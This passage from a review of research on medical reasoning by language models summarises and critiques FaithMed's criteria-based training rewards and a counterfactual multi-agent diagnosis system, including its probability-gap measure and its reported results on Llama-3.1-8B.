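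*FaithMed* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to medical exam questions. It turned the steps of evidence-based medicine (asking a clear question, finding evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and reviewing the decision) into 15 yes-or-no criteria, which a medical expert reviewed. During training, a language model judged each step against the relevant criteria. The larger of two small models reached 61.2% accuracy, compared with 56.5% when it was rewarded only for correct answers. Its score for applying evidence to the patient rose from 23.3 to 41.4. Some of that increase is to be expected, because the same criteria were used to reward the model and to evaluate it.

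In both projects, a judge reads the written reasoning and decides whether it fits the evidence. This makes the reasoning easier for a clinician to check, but it can't show that the reasoning produced the answer. To directly reward the model for using the evidence, developers would have to change the evidence during training and reward the model only when its answer changes appropriately. They would also have to avoid teaching it to believe every document, including false ones like the trial reports about mustard gas used in the experiments.

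### Testing findings before making the diagnosis

*Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that makes counterfactual tests part of the diagnostic process. Several copies of a language model play medical specialists. One copy first lists three possible diagnoses. For each diagnosis, the specialists pick out the supporting findings and edit the case, for example by changing "fever present" to "no fever", making severe pain mild or inserting a new finding. They then discuss how the edits affected the model's confidence. The system tests findings in the case description, but the same procedure could be applied to retrieved snippets.

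The researchers measure the effect of an edit as

gap = | P(original diagnosis, given the original case) − P(new diagnosis, given the edited case) |

If the diagnosis stays the same, this is an ordinary counterfactual test, and a large gap is direct evidence that the finding influenced the model. If the diagnosis changes, the formula compares the probabilities of two different diseases. For example, if the model gives pulmonary embolism a probability of 0.80 before an edit and pneumonia a probability of 0.80 after it, the gap is zero even though the edit changed the diagnosis. The system partly corrects for this by considering how different the two diagnoses are when it selects edits for discussion. It would be simpler to compare the probability of the original diagnosis before and after the edit.

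In tests with Llama-3.1-8B, when an edit left the diagnosis unchanged, confidence still fell in 79% to 90% of cases, depending on the dataset. You et al. take this as evidence that the system had identified the critical findings. A comparison with edits to unimportant findings would strengthen the argument. Testing edited cases does seem to improve the diagnoses. The system solved 13 of 30 difficult cases with the edited cases and 7 without them, though this is a small sample.

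The measured gaps inform the final diagnosis but do not determine it. If at least 75% of the specialists agree, the system adopts their diagnosis. Otherwise, another copy of the model acts as judge and chooses from the original three diagnoses. Neither the specialists nor the judge has to use the test results. In one published case, a man developed fluid in his lungs after a brain hemorrhage. The edits shown in the example altered signs such as frothy secretions and crackling breath sounds, which occur with many causes of fluid in the lungs, but none changed the hemorrhage. The judge correctly chose pulmonary edema due to brain injury and gave the hemorrhage and the timing as its main reasons. The researchers would have to remove the hemorrhage and run the judge again to find out whether it decided the case.
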